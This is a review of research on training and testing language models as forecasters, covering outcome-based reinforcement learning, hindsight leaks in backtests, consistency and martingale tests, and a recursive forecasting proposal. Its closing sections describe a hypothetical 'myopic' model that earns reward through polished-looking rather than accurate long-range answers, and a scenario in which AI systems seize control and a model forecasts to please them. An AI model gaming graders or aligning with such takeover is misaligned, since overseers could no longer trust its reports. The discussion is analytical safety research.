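Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. When they trained a model with the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, 7.9% were in that range. The main results below all come from training without the division.

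### Questions, data and results

Turtel and colleagues started with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and chose a random forecast date between each question's opening and its scheduled close. They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. They trained the model on the questions in date order and used each one only once, because a second pass taught it what had happened instead of how to forecast.

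Prediction markets don't offer enough questions for large-scale training, so Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions from news articles in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. One language model reads an article and writes up to three questions that it answers, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Another model checks that the article settles each question, picks the best one and removes hints. Before hints were removed, more than 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer. About 248,000 articles produced 745,000 draft questions, of which 52,183 were kept for the OpenForesight dataset. Training on unfiltered drafts made a model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints.

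These questions are open-ended, so the model gives an answer and the probability that it is right. When trained with a Brier reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A guess with a 5% chance of being right gains only 0.0025 points on average, so the reward did little to encourage guessing. Chandak and colleagues added a one-point bonus for a correct answer, which raises that average gain to 0.0525 without changing the best probability to report. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

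In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues write each question using only articles from before the forecast date, which keeps hindsight out of the wording. A separate model with access to later news decides the outcome. They sample four forecasts per question and reward them with the log score. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic describes training on questions that all ask whether an event will occur before some date. Mantic found that training was more stable with Brier rewards than with log rewards. In *AlphaBet*, the model searches for news itself and forecasts each event at several dates.

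| Study | Model | Training questions | Time to resolution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | 10,000, later 110,000 | Random date before closing | Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion | About 52,000, plus 2,000 from Metaculus | News stops a month before | Better Brier score than a model about 15 times larger |
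| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3, 32 billion | 5,120 | Days to several weeks | Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on Metaculus questions |
| Mantic | gpt-oss, 120 billion | About 10,000 | Under two years | Metaculus score from 38.6 to 45.8 |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion | 1,028 events at 3,965 dates | Several dates before resolution | Multi-option Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 |

The rows can't be ranked because the test questions differ. The Metaculus score is a rescaled log score, on which answering 50% to every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The multi-option Brier score adds the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2.

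The gains are large for such small models. With seven forecasts combined per question, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.190, better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's o1, a leading model when the study began. Polymarket's prices scored much better than both, at 0.151.

### Have models caught up with superforecasters?

On questions that resolve quickly, the best AI systems may now be as accurate as elite human forecasters. The evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). ForecastBench has "dataset questions", which a program generates from statistics such as share prices and conflict counts, and "market questions" from forecasting sites.

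The institute found no statistically significant difference between the leading systems and superforecasters, though this does not show that there is none. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The system searches for news in several stages and combines forecasts from several models, so its accuracy is not direct evidence for outcome-based training.

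Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published the same month, objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, although experiments in the Good Judgment Project had found that teams outperform individuals. Good Judgment also complains that many market questions, such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are unlike the problems decision-makers bring to it. Good Judgment forecasts for clients, so it has a stake in the outcome. But the institute has to extrapolate from the 2024 forecasts to newer questions, and it concedes that this becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

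The superforecasters' answers were only two years old in July 2026, so none of the scored ones can have been about events more than two years ahead. New AI systems have even shorter records when they are first ranked, because they join a preliminary leaderboard about ten days after submission and the main one after 50. Some market questions have distant deadlines, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that ForecastBench scores unresolved questions against the human crowd's forecast. A system can do well on those questions by agreeing with the crowd.

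### Early resolution gives the answer away

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, and a question asks whether it will happen within ten years. The correct forecast is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Two years after a developer asks many questions of this kind, about 10% will have resolved, all of them yes, because a question can't resolve no until the ten years are over. A model trained only on the resolved questions learns to answer 100%. On new ten-year questions, its expected Brier score would be 0.60, compared with 0.24 for the correct forecast.

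Adding short questions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 two-year questions and 1,000 ten-year questions about events with this same yearly risk. After two years, all the two-year questions have resolved, about 98 of them yes. Only about 98 of the ten-year questions have resolved, all of them yes. From these resolved questions, the model learns to predict 10% when the deadline is two years away and 100% when it is ten years away.

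Early resolution can also favour the answer "no". If someone had asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the question could have resolved before 2026 only if she died. *Pitfalls* found questions like this in published test sets, where a forecaster who knew the test date could have worked out the answers without forecasting. They made up at least 3.8% of a dataset by Halawi and colleagues and at least 10% of one by Tao and colleagues.

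The remedy is to keep only questions whose original deadline has passed. Turtel and colleagues did this for their 1,265 test questions but don't mention doing so for their training questions. Mantic's "before this date" questions are the type most prone to the bias, and Mantic doesn't report how it handled deadlines.

Training only on questions written after a model's cutoff avoids bias, but it also rules out long questions for years. A model with a 2025 cutoff couldn't train on a ten-year question written after that date until at least 2035.

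Forecasting when an event will happen doesn't get around this, because an early score covers only the early part of the forecast. Mantic's model describes the timing of an event with a set of curves that give the probability of it happening by any deadline. After two years, a developer could score the part of the forecast that covers those two years, whether or not the event has happened. But suppose two forecasts are identical for the first two years, reaching 10%, and then one rises to 40% by year ten while the other stays flat. Both would earn the same reward at two years.

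### Other leaks in backtests

Even when deadlines are handled correctly, later information can still reach the model. Search engines' date limits are unreliable, partly because websites update pages without changing the publication date. Even old articles can leak information, because today's search rankings can reflect later events. *Pitfalls* describes a search for "wuhan", restricted to dates before December 2018, that prominently showed pages about the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Chandak and colleagues use fixed monthly news archives instead of live search engines.

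Writing questions with hindsight causes a related problem, because a question can give away its own answer. One question in a dataset that Dai and colleagues generated from news is whether someone will find a body inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless it had happened. Simple classifiers could answer over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting such clues.

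A model's training data may also include events after its stated cutoff, so the release date is a safer limit. Qwen3 has no official cutoff, and its developers released it in April 2025. Chandak and colleagues therefore tested it only on events from May onwards, whereas *Future-as-Label* used forecast dates from February. Qwen3's original training data may have included some of those answers, but probably not many, since its Brier score on the Metaculus questions before it was trained on forecasting was 0.247, almost the same as answering 50% to everything.

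Training on outcomes can also leak information about the test questions. Mantic's training questions date from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions come from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The model therefore learned from news and outcomes that came after the test questions, which may explain some of its 7-point gain. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing test questions with forecast dates later than the last training outcome.

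### The rewards for predicting no change

Dramatic events are so rare over short periods that a forecaster can ignore them with little effect on its score. An event with a 5% yearly chance has a 0.43% chance in any given month. On monthly questions about such events, a model that always answers zero has an expected Brier score only 0.00002 worse than one that gives the true probability. On a ten-year question, the gap is 0.16, almost 9,000 times as large. Monthly questions therefore do almost nothing to teach a model the difference between a 5% yearly risk and no risk at all.

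Log rewards penalise false certainty more heavily, but developers usually limit them to keep training stable. *Future-as-Label* keeps forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. In the monthly example, a model that always answered 0.1% would lose only about 0.003 points on average.

On Mantic's benchmark, a forecaster that answers 18.8% to every question, the share that resolved yes in the previous tournament, scores 22.3 points, nearly half of the trained model's 45.8. The trained model clearly does more than apply the base rate, but Mantic doesn't report how much of the model's improvement came from distinguishing between questions and how much from lowering probabilities across the board.

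Questions written from news articles are slanted the other way, toward change, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. A question about who will become Ukraine's prime minister, for example, implies that someone will. A model trained on market questions may therefore learn to expect too little change, while one trained on news questions may learn to expect too much. Mixing the two might balance these errors for one-month forecasts, but the same mix would be wrong for 20-year forecasts, because many more things change in 20 years.

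### Fresh news and market prices

Much of a model's accuracy on questions that resolve quickly comes from recent news. Ye and colleagues tested their trained model on the same questions with and without the articles it had previously found. Its multi-option Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.628 with the articles and 0.765 without them, close to the 0.771 from giving every option the same probability. Training made a smaller difference, improving the score by about 0.06 when the trained and untrained models read the same articles.

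Recent news becomes less useful for forecasting as the horizon grows. Suppose a government's approval rating tends to return to a normal level, closing a tenth of the gap each month. Today's rating then explains 81% of the variation in next month's rating, 8% of the variation a year ahead, and practically none of it after ten years. A model can earn high rewards on monthly questions by finding the latest poll, but for a ten-year forecast it would need to know the normal level and what might change it.

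An even easier shortcut is to copy market prices. Good Judgment cites a Forecasting Research Institute finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It also describes a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market-based trackers and did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market gave it a chance in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one correct forecast is little evidence that superforecasters can reliably beat the market.

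Some researchers use market prices in training or evaluation on purpose. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a price is a better training target than an outcome when similar events are rare, because a single yes or no gives little information about the underlying probability. It also argues that a model trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) judges models by how closely they match market probabilities, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that did this better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This measure is hard to apply to questions about 2060, because few questions that distant have a market price, and interest rates distort the prices that exist.

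### Thousands of questions about the same few months

Training questions come from the period between a model's cutoff and the present, so thousands of them can depend on the same few causes. The 5,120 training forecasts in *Future-as-Label* date from July 2024 to January 2025, a period with only one US presidential election. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on economic indicators during a boom and then performs badly in a downturn. Generating more questions about the same months wouldn't fix this, because none of them would cover a downturn.

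Scoring can also reward gambling when many questions share a cause. Suppose an election that either side is equally likely to win determines the answers to 100 questions. A model that answers 50% to each gets a Brier score of 0.25. A model that treats one side's victory as certain gets either 0 or 1, for a worse average of 0.5. But if several models gamble and some pick each side, those that picked the winner will score 0 and top the leaderboard. Training on those questions after the election would similarly reinforce whichever assumption about the winner happened to be right.

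Putting the questions in date order stops a model from learning about later events before it forecasts earlier ones. But *Pitfalls* points out that it also shortens the effective horizon. When the model reaches a question about December, it has already learned from training what happened in October and November, even if its original cutoff was in June. *Pitfalls* suggests penalising memorisation, but doesn't say how. Chandak and colleagues noticed no real difference between date order and random order, so the effect may have been small for their questions.

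Lee and colleagues propose training on older events that models don't remember well, such as which of two quantities turned out larger, and on invented histories in which events went differently. Either could expose a model to more than one set of economic and political conditions, as could training a model from scratch on old text. But invented histories depend on someone's judgment of what would have followed, so a model might learn that person's mistakes.

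### Does the skill carry over to longer horizons?

The most encouraging result is better calibration. In *Future-as-Label*, training reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.22 to 0.10 on Metaculus questions. Chandak and colleagues found that forecasting training also improved calibration on tests of science and general knowledge, which suggests that the model learned something general about how often it is wrong. That could help at any horizon, much as experienced forecasters seemed to benefit from their sense of uncertainty when predicting the results of long trials. The training also made the model's forecasts about events up to 2028 more consistent with one another, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

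However, a correction learned on one-month questions might make ten-year forecasts worse. Suppose an untrained model gives 40% to events that have a 20% chance of happening within a month, and training teaches it to halve its estimates. If it also gives 40% to a ten-year event that does have a 40% chance, halving that estimate would make it less accurate. Models that are never rewarded on distant questions might also put little effort into them.

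Ye and colleagues provide some evidence that training helps more on the longer questions in a test. They compared a model trained to forecast each event at several dates with one trained to forecast each event only once. The first model's Brier score was better by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before resolution, but by only 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of resolution. However, early forecasts leave more room for improvement, and the first model had nearly four times as many training cases.

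*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports what looks like the reverse. Guo, Huang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to predict share returns and scored it from 0 to 100 on the direction and size of its predictions. Over 1 to 10 trading days, it scored 56.4 and the general-purpose model GLM-5.3 scored 48.9. Over 21 to 126 trading days (about one to six months), which the paper calls "long" horizons, the trained model scored 52.3 and GLM-5.3 scored 57.4.

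This is weak evidence that short-range training damages longer forecasts, because nearly half of the training tasks had long horizons. The comparison may also be unfair, because GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, after most of the outcomes were known, and its training data may have included some of the earlier ones. Its average score was about 64 in the first two test periods but 28 in the last, while a simple rule that follows recent price trends stayed near 42 throughout. News reports in the training data would also reveal a large move over six months more easily than a small move on one day.

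Guo and colleagues also kept only tasks where the available evidence pointed towards what happened. When they used all 412 candidate tasks from the last period, the trained model's score for that period fell from 54.2 to 35.2, and GLM-5.3's fell from 28.1 to 19.3.

### Theory and experiments on time series

*Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer, mathematical reason to worry about short training horizons. It studies models that predict the next state of a system and then use that prediction to predict the state after it. In chaotic systems, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If errors grow by a factor of 1.65 a day, two models with errors of 0.1% and 0.2% after one day will have errors of about 9% and 18% after ten. Training on one-day forecasts gives little reason to prefer the better model, because the two errors differ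 by only 0.1 percentage points at that horizon.

The proof compares a model trained on a short horizon with one trained on a long horizon. It divides the short-trained model's extra error at long range by the long-trained model's extra error at short range. This ratio grows exponentially with the gap between the two horizons in chaotic systems, and in proportion to the gap in systems that repeat a cycle. A model must get the early steps right to predict well far ahead, but getting them right doesn't guarantee a good distant forecast.

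But Aceituno and colleagues also prove that longer horizons make training harder, because the error rises and falls more often as the model's parameters change, and training can get stuck in one of the dips. In their tests on four simulated systems and on climate, sea temperature and share price data, the best training horizon was longer than one step but usually differed from the horizon they wanted to forecast. In one of the simulated systems, more computing time made longer training horizons worthwhile.

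Ma, Mu and colleagues (2026) appear to contradict this in *To See Far, Look Close*. The standard way to forecast 720 steps of a time series is to train a model to predict all of them at once. They instead trained models to predict a shorter block, such as 96 steps, and applied them repeatedly, feeding the predictions back in as input. Across eight types of model, this generally worked better than training directly on the full horizon. Their explanation is that errors at distant steps dominate training and keep the model from learning short-term patterns.

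The two results are more compatible than they seem, because even the "short" models in the experiments by Ma and colleagues predicted 96 steps in most of the datasets, and none was trained to predict just one step. Aceituno and colleagues also found that a moderate horizon works best. Both results suggest training over a moderate horizon and repeating the forecast to reach further ahead.

Applying this to world events would be difficult. A language model usually answers a question about 2050 directly, without first forecasting 2027 and using the result to forecast 2028. A developer could ask it to work year by year, but the proofs by Aceituno and colleagues assume that each state of the system determines the next, that the model can observe everything relevant, and that the training data cover every state the system visits. None of these assumptions holds for politics or technology. The experiments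 by Ma and colleagues used data such as traffic and electricity records, which repeat daily patterns that a model can learn from a short stretch. Their 720 steps amount to five days of weather, a month of traffic or about two years of exchange rates.

None of these studies measured accuracy over decades, and most measured it over days or weeks. Developers could test now whether training on one-month questions prepares a model for one-year questions. They could train one copy of a model on questions that resolve within a month and another on questions that take a year, then compare both on later one-year questions whose deadlines have all passed. If the first copy did worse, that would be a reason for caution about relying on it for forecasts about 2050.

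## Scoring forecasts by their consistency and by later forecasts

Anyone can already check a forecast about 2050 against the forecaster's other answers. If a model gives a 60% chance that world population will pass 10 billion by the end of 2050, and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one answer is wrong. The model's answers in 2030 and 2040 will be further evidence, because rational forecasts change over time only in certain ways. One proposal is to train models on those later answers before the outcome is known.

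### Measuring a contradiction

A consistency check tests whether probabilities on related questions obey the laws of probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) defines ten of them. For example, a model that gives event P a 20% chance, and event Q a 50% chance if P happens, should give a 10% chance to both happening.

The arbitrage measure expresses each violation as a trading profit, so that violations of different checks can be compared. It treats the model's probabilities as prices that a trader can move. A trader who moves a price from $p$ to $p'$ earns $\ln(p'/p)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$ if it doesn't. The measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee.

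In the population example, the trader moves both prices from 60% to 50%. Exactly one of the two statements will turn out true. The trader loses 0.182 on that one, since $\ln(0.5/0.6) = -0.182$, and gains $\ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223$ on the other. The profit is 0.041 either way. In general, if a model gives probability $a$ to an event and $b$ to its opposite, the violation is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right),$$

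which is zero when $a$ and $b$ add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the violation is 0.01 or more, which is about what 50% and 60% produce. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by 10 points, but their violation is 0.057, because an error of a few points matters more near 0 or 1.

A second, "frequentist" measure allows for random scatter. It is based on a hypothetical consistent forecaster who estimates each probability from a limited number of simulations, and it measures how far the model's answers fall outside that forecaster's normal scatter.

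### Does consistency track accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested versions of eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions that a model had generated from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024. The table shows how strongly arbitrage violations correlated with Brier scores across forecasters. A high positive figure means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The last column comes from applying each condition to a forecaster who answers 50% to every question.

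| Check | Site questions | News questions | Does "always 50%" pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| An event is no likelier than something it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| "P and Q" stays within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
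| "P or Q" stays within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q without P" | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| P equals the average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q", weighted by the chance of Q | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The combined arbitrage measure was only slightly more informative about forecasting than MMLU, a general exam that doesn't test forecasting. Models that do better on one task tend to do better on others, and the models' error rates on MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. The frequentist measure was more informative, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

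The conditional checks are more promising, since they did well on both sets of questions. On the news questions, the three checks with the highest correlations are also the three that a forecaster would fail by answering 50% to every question. That makes sense, because passing them requires probabilities that are consistent with each other across several events. But there were few forecasters, the highest of ten correlations is always partly luck, and none of the questions ran for more than a few months.

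To extend the method to a longer horizon, Paleka and colleagues generated 900 questions resolving by 2028 and turned them into 3,000 sets of related questions. Developers can already use these sets to compare new models. When the questions resolve, researchers will also be able to check whether the models that were consistent in 2024 were more accurate about events up to four years away, which for now is an assumption.

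Chandak and colleagues used the 2028 questions to test their 8-billion-parameter model before and after training it on news questions that resolve quickly. Training reduced arbitrage violations by 15% overall and frequentist violations by 4%. (Their main text gives 44% and 19%, which doesn't match their table. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the same model, also gives the smaller figures.) Violations fell by 75% on the limits for "P and Q", but only by 15% and 3% on the two conditional checks that had tracked accuracy best.

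The simplest check is whether the probabilities a model gives to an event and its opposite sum to 100%. Violations on this check rose by 46%, from 0.043 to 0.063, which is equivalent to going from 60% on both sides of a question to 62%. A model can evidently get better at short-range forecasting while its forecasts about 2028 become less consistent.

Forcing a model to be consistent doesn't make it accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and replaces its answers with the trader's corrected prices. The program's answers became more consistent on the checks it corrected for, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its Brier scores reliably improved. This may be because a correction can remove a contradiction without adding any information, as when 60% and 60% become 50% and 50% in the population example. Paleka and colleagues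 warn that a model trained on consistency could learn only to pass the checks.

### A rational forecast equals the expected next forecast

Under the last of the ten checks, a forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts one would make after learning the answer to another question. The same rule applies to forecasts made at different times.

Let $p_t$ be the probability that a rational forecaster gives to an outcome $U$ at time $t$, using the information $I_t$. Before the next forecast, the forecaster will learn one of several possible pieces of news, $s$. By the law of total probability,

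$$p_t = \sum_s \Pr(s\mid I_t)\,\Pr(U\mid I_t,s) = \mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}\mid I_t],$$

because $\Pr(U\mid I_t,s)$ is what the next forecast will be if the news is $s$. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If forecasters expect to be at 40% next year on average, they should be at 40% now.

The rule concerns the average change, so a forecaster can still know which way a forecast will probably move. Someone who gives nuclear war a 1% chance this century will probably lower that slightly after another peaceful year, but a small chance of a large increase balances the likely small decrease.

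Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test that doesn't require knowing what the news was or how it should have changed the forecast. They define movement as the squared change in the forecast, and the uncertainty of a forecast $p$ as $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 0.5. Suppose a forecast of 0.3 is equally likely to become 0.5 or 0.1. The movement is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ in both cases. Uncertainty starts at 0.21 and becomes 0.25 or 0.09, an average of 0.17, so the expected reduction is also 0.04.

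The two are always equal on average for a rational forecaster, because the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction simplifies to

$$(2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1}).$$

The forecaster already knows the first factor, and the second averages zero. People who overreact to news or forget the base rate change their forecasts too much for what they learn, while people who cling to their first opinion change them too little.

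Uncertainty can never exceed 0.25, so a rational forecaster's expected total movement on a question can't exceed 0.25 either, regardless of the number of revisions. For a forecast that starts at 50%, total movement above 2.69 is enough to reject the hypothesis that the forecaster is rational with 95% confidence. Each swing between 30% and 70% adds 0.16, so passing that threshold takes 17 swings, or 17 years of annual revisions on one question. Pooling many questions is faster, but big news moves many long-range forecasts together, so their movements aren't independent.

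Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, so this seems to be a stable habit that an organiser could measure before distant questions resolve. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair showed almost no excess movement once the researchers had removed rapid fluctuations.

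The test also misses some errors. A forecaster who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass, even though the change is predictable, because the first factor is zero at 50%. A forecaster who never revised a forecast would also pass, because both movement and uncertainty reduction would be zero.

### Numerical forecasts without outcomes

Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, devised similar tests for numerical forecasts, such as forecasts of next year's inflation. Economists normally test such forecasts against the published figure, but agencies sometimes revise that figure heavily, so some of these tests use a later forecast instead. If forecasters are rational, the typical revision from a two-year forecast to a one-month forecast of the same quantity should be at least as large as the typical revision from a one-year forecast to that one-month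 forecast.

Another test uses only how much the forecasts vary. Forecasts made closer to the event use more information, so they should vary more from one target date to the next. For the approval rating in the earlier example, which drifts back to a normal level, a rational forecaster's year-ahead forecasts would have about a tenth of the variance of the month-ahead ones. If the year-ahead forecasts vary as much as the month-ahead ones, the forecaster is treating noise as information.

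Patton and Timmermann applied their tests to the US Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of growth and inflation. The usual comparisons with outcomes often detected no departures from rationality, while some of the new tests did. Some of the tests don't use outcomes, so a researcher could run them on 25-year forecasts decades before the target dates, but would still need years of repeated forecasts for many dates.

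Patton and Timmermann acknowledge that these are tests of internal consistency. If someone simulated an imaginary economy, forecast it perfectly, and presented the results as forecasts of the real economy, those forecasts would pass the outcome-free tests.

### How language models revise their forecasts

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the martingale property to language models. A second model reads the text of the model being tested and judges what probability it expresses before and after a stretch of reasoning. The score is the slope of a regression of the change in probability on the starting probability. It should be zero, and a positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. At a score of 0.04, a forecast that starts at 80% moves upward by 2.4 percentage points more, on average,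 than one that starts at 20%.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, arguments about values and decisions on academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. The average was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for questions about values. On the forecasting questions, set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. At a score of zero, the fitted Brier score was just under 0.25, about the same as always answering 50%, and at 0.04 it was worse than that. The link was therefore found among weak forecasters and may not hold for good ones.

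Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite problem, with models overreacting to new results in every dataset analyzed. They ran both the Martingale Score and Augenblick and Rabin's test on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose chemicals or proteins to test over several rounds and received the results of each round. Their beliefs moved about three times as much in the first update as in later ones.

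These findings can be reconciled, because the models in the earlier study reasoned without new evidence. A model might become more confident in its first opinion when it reasons alone, but abandon that opinion too quickly when new data arrive.

Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers had used both tests. Researchers can't measure a model's belief exactly, and random measurement errors look like overreaction. Suppose a forecaster stays at exactly 30% for 25 annual revisions, but each recorded figure has an error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The recorded movement would be about $25\times2\times0.05^2 = 0.125$, although the forecast never changed. In a simulation, the tests wrongly showed that a perfectly rational agent overreacted until they were corrected for measurement error. The models' overreaction remained after the correction. Random errors push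 the Martingale Score down, so they can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

In a third study, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) found that models reacted too little to news. They gave small models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, a news item about a Metaculus question and compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the site's crowd forecast. Across 1,613 pairs of questions and news items, the models often moved in the right direction, but much less than the crowd. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the crowd's change covered everything that had happened since the question's start date, while the model read only one item.

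Larger models with research tools do use new evidence. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), the average Brier score of forecasts by 12 models improved from 0.670 to 0.606 as events unfolded. The improvement between consecutive forecasts was about ten times larger when a lot of new evidence had appeared than when little had. The market's score improved more over the same period, from 0.597 to 0.438.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found in experiments and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most of this year's news is weak evidence about 2060, so forecasters may overreact more often than they underreact on distant questions.

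### Using the next forecast as the answer

If a forecast should equal the expected next forecast, an organiser could score it against the next forecast instead of waiting for the outcome. An earlier proposal applied this to people. The organiser asks whether there will be a nuclear war by 2100, and also what probability people will give to that in five years. The second question resolves in five years. The organiser can then ask people to predict the forecast five years after that, and so on, reaching 2100 in about 15 steps. The forecaster who described the idea expected methods like this to help only slightly.

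A later forecast is a proxy for the outcome in the sense used by Witkowski and colleagues. A rational later forecast is unbiased, by the martingale property, and less noisy than the outcome. But the benefit depends on the later forecasters being rational. If they share a mistake, the method rewards today's forecasters for predicting that mistake.

Computer scientists already use this idea in temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the next one. The standard rule is

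$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\right].$$

In forecasting, $V(s)$ is the current forecast and $V(s')$ is the next one. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The immediate reward $r$ is zero because there is no outcome yet, and $\gamma$ is 1 because later results count in full. If a model says 40% in August and 50% in September, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the rule moves its August estimate to 41%. At the last step, the outcome (1 or 0) replaces the next forecast.

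The outcome affects the earlier forecasts only gradually. Suppose a model forecasts the same kind of event in August, September and October, starting at 50% in each month, and the event always happens. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the first round changes only the October forecast, to 75%. In the second round, the September forecast rises to 62.5% because the October forecast is now higher. The August forecast first changes in the third round, to 56.3%.

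This is a serious limitation for distant questions, because a developer can replay thousands of finished short questions, but 2050 will happen only once. Until then, training on a chain of forecasts about 2050 can make the forecasts agree with each other without adding any information from the outcome. A language model applies what it learns from one question to others, so outcomes on questions that end this year might improve its later forecasts in other chains. This would work only if the last year before a 2050 deadline resembles the last year before a deadline today.

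### Recursive forecasting

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a version of this idea for language models in April 2026. Arun's *Recursive forecasting* is more about getting a model to use abilities it already has than about teaching it to forecast.

The post begins with a fictional model in August 2032. Its forecasts are excellent for the next few weeks and better than the best human forecasters' at one month. When asked about the presidential election in November, it gives a polished and persuasive answer, but events don't unfold as it predicted, even on points that its short-range record suggests it should have got right. This happens because developers could reward it for accuracy only on questions that resolved within about a month. On longer-range questions, another model graded the answer immediately, so training rewarded answers that looked good.

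The worry is that a model may be "myopic", meaning that it aims only at rewards it will receive soon after answering. Such a model gains from accuracy on a one-month question but from polish on a three-month question. The example is hypothetical, and Arun offers no evidence that any real model behaves this way. But current training methods make it plausible, and a developer who looked only at short-range scores wouldn't notice.

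Arun proposes breaking the distant question into steps short enough to reward. For the election on 7 November, the chain of steps works as follows.

- On 7 August, the developer asks the model to predict its September answer, which will itself be a prediction of its October answer. Suppose it says 55%.
- On 7 September, the developer asks it to predict its October answer. It says 60%, so the August answer gets a loss of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$.
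- On 7 October, the developer asks for the chance that the candidate will win. It says 70%, and the September answer gets a loss of 0.01.
- On 7 November the candidate wins, and the October answer gets a loss of 0.09.

The argument works backwards from the election. In October the model's best strategy is to be accurate, because the result will arrive within a month. In September its best strategy is to predict an accurate October answer, which means giving an honest probability. The same argument applies to August. The developer explains this to the model, so the method might work before any training, if the model believes the developer will follow through.

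### Why the last step needs the real outcome

Without the final comparison with the real result, a model could say 90% every month and never be penalized. If the candidate's true chance is 60%, that comparison gives a forecast of 90% an expected Brier score of 0.33, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 60%. Only this final penalty gives the model a reason to make its October answer accurate, and every earlier answer depends on October's.

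The developer must therefore still control the rewards when the outcome arrives. Arun worries mainly about a future in which AI systems have seized control. A model asked whether this will happen might give whatever answer it predicts those systems will reward. Stopping the chain just before the takeover wouldn't help, because the last model in the chain could still predict that its rewards would come from the new controllers. Arun recommends the method mainly for events that will resolve well before any such takeover, which rules out some of the questions people most want answered.

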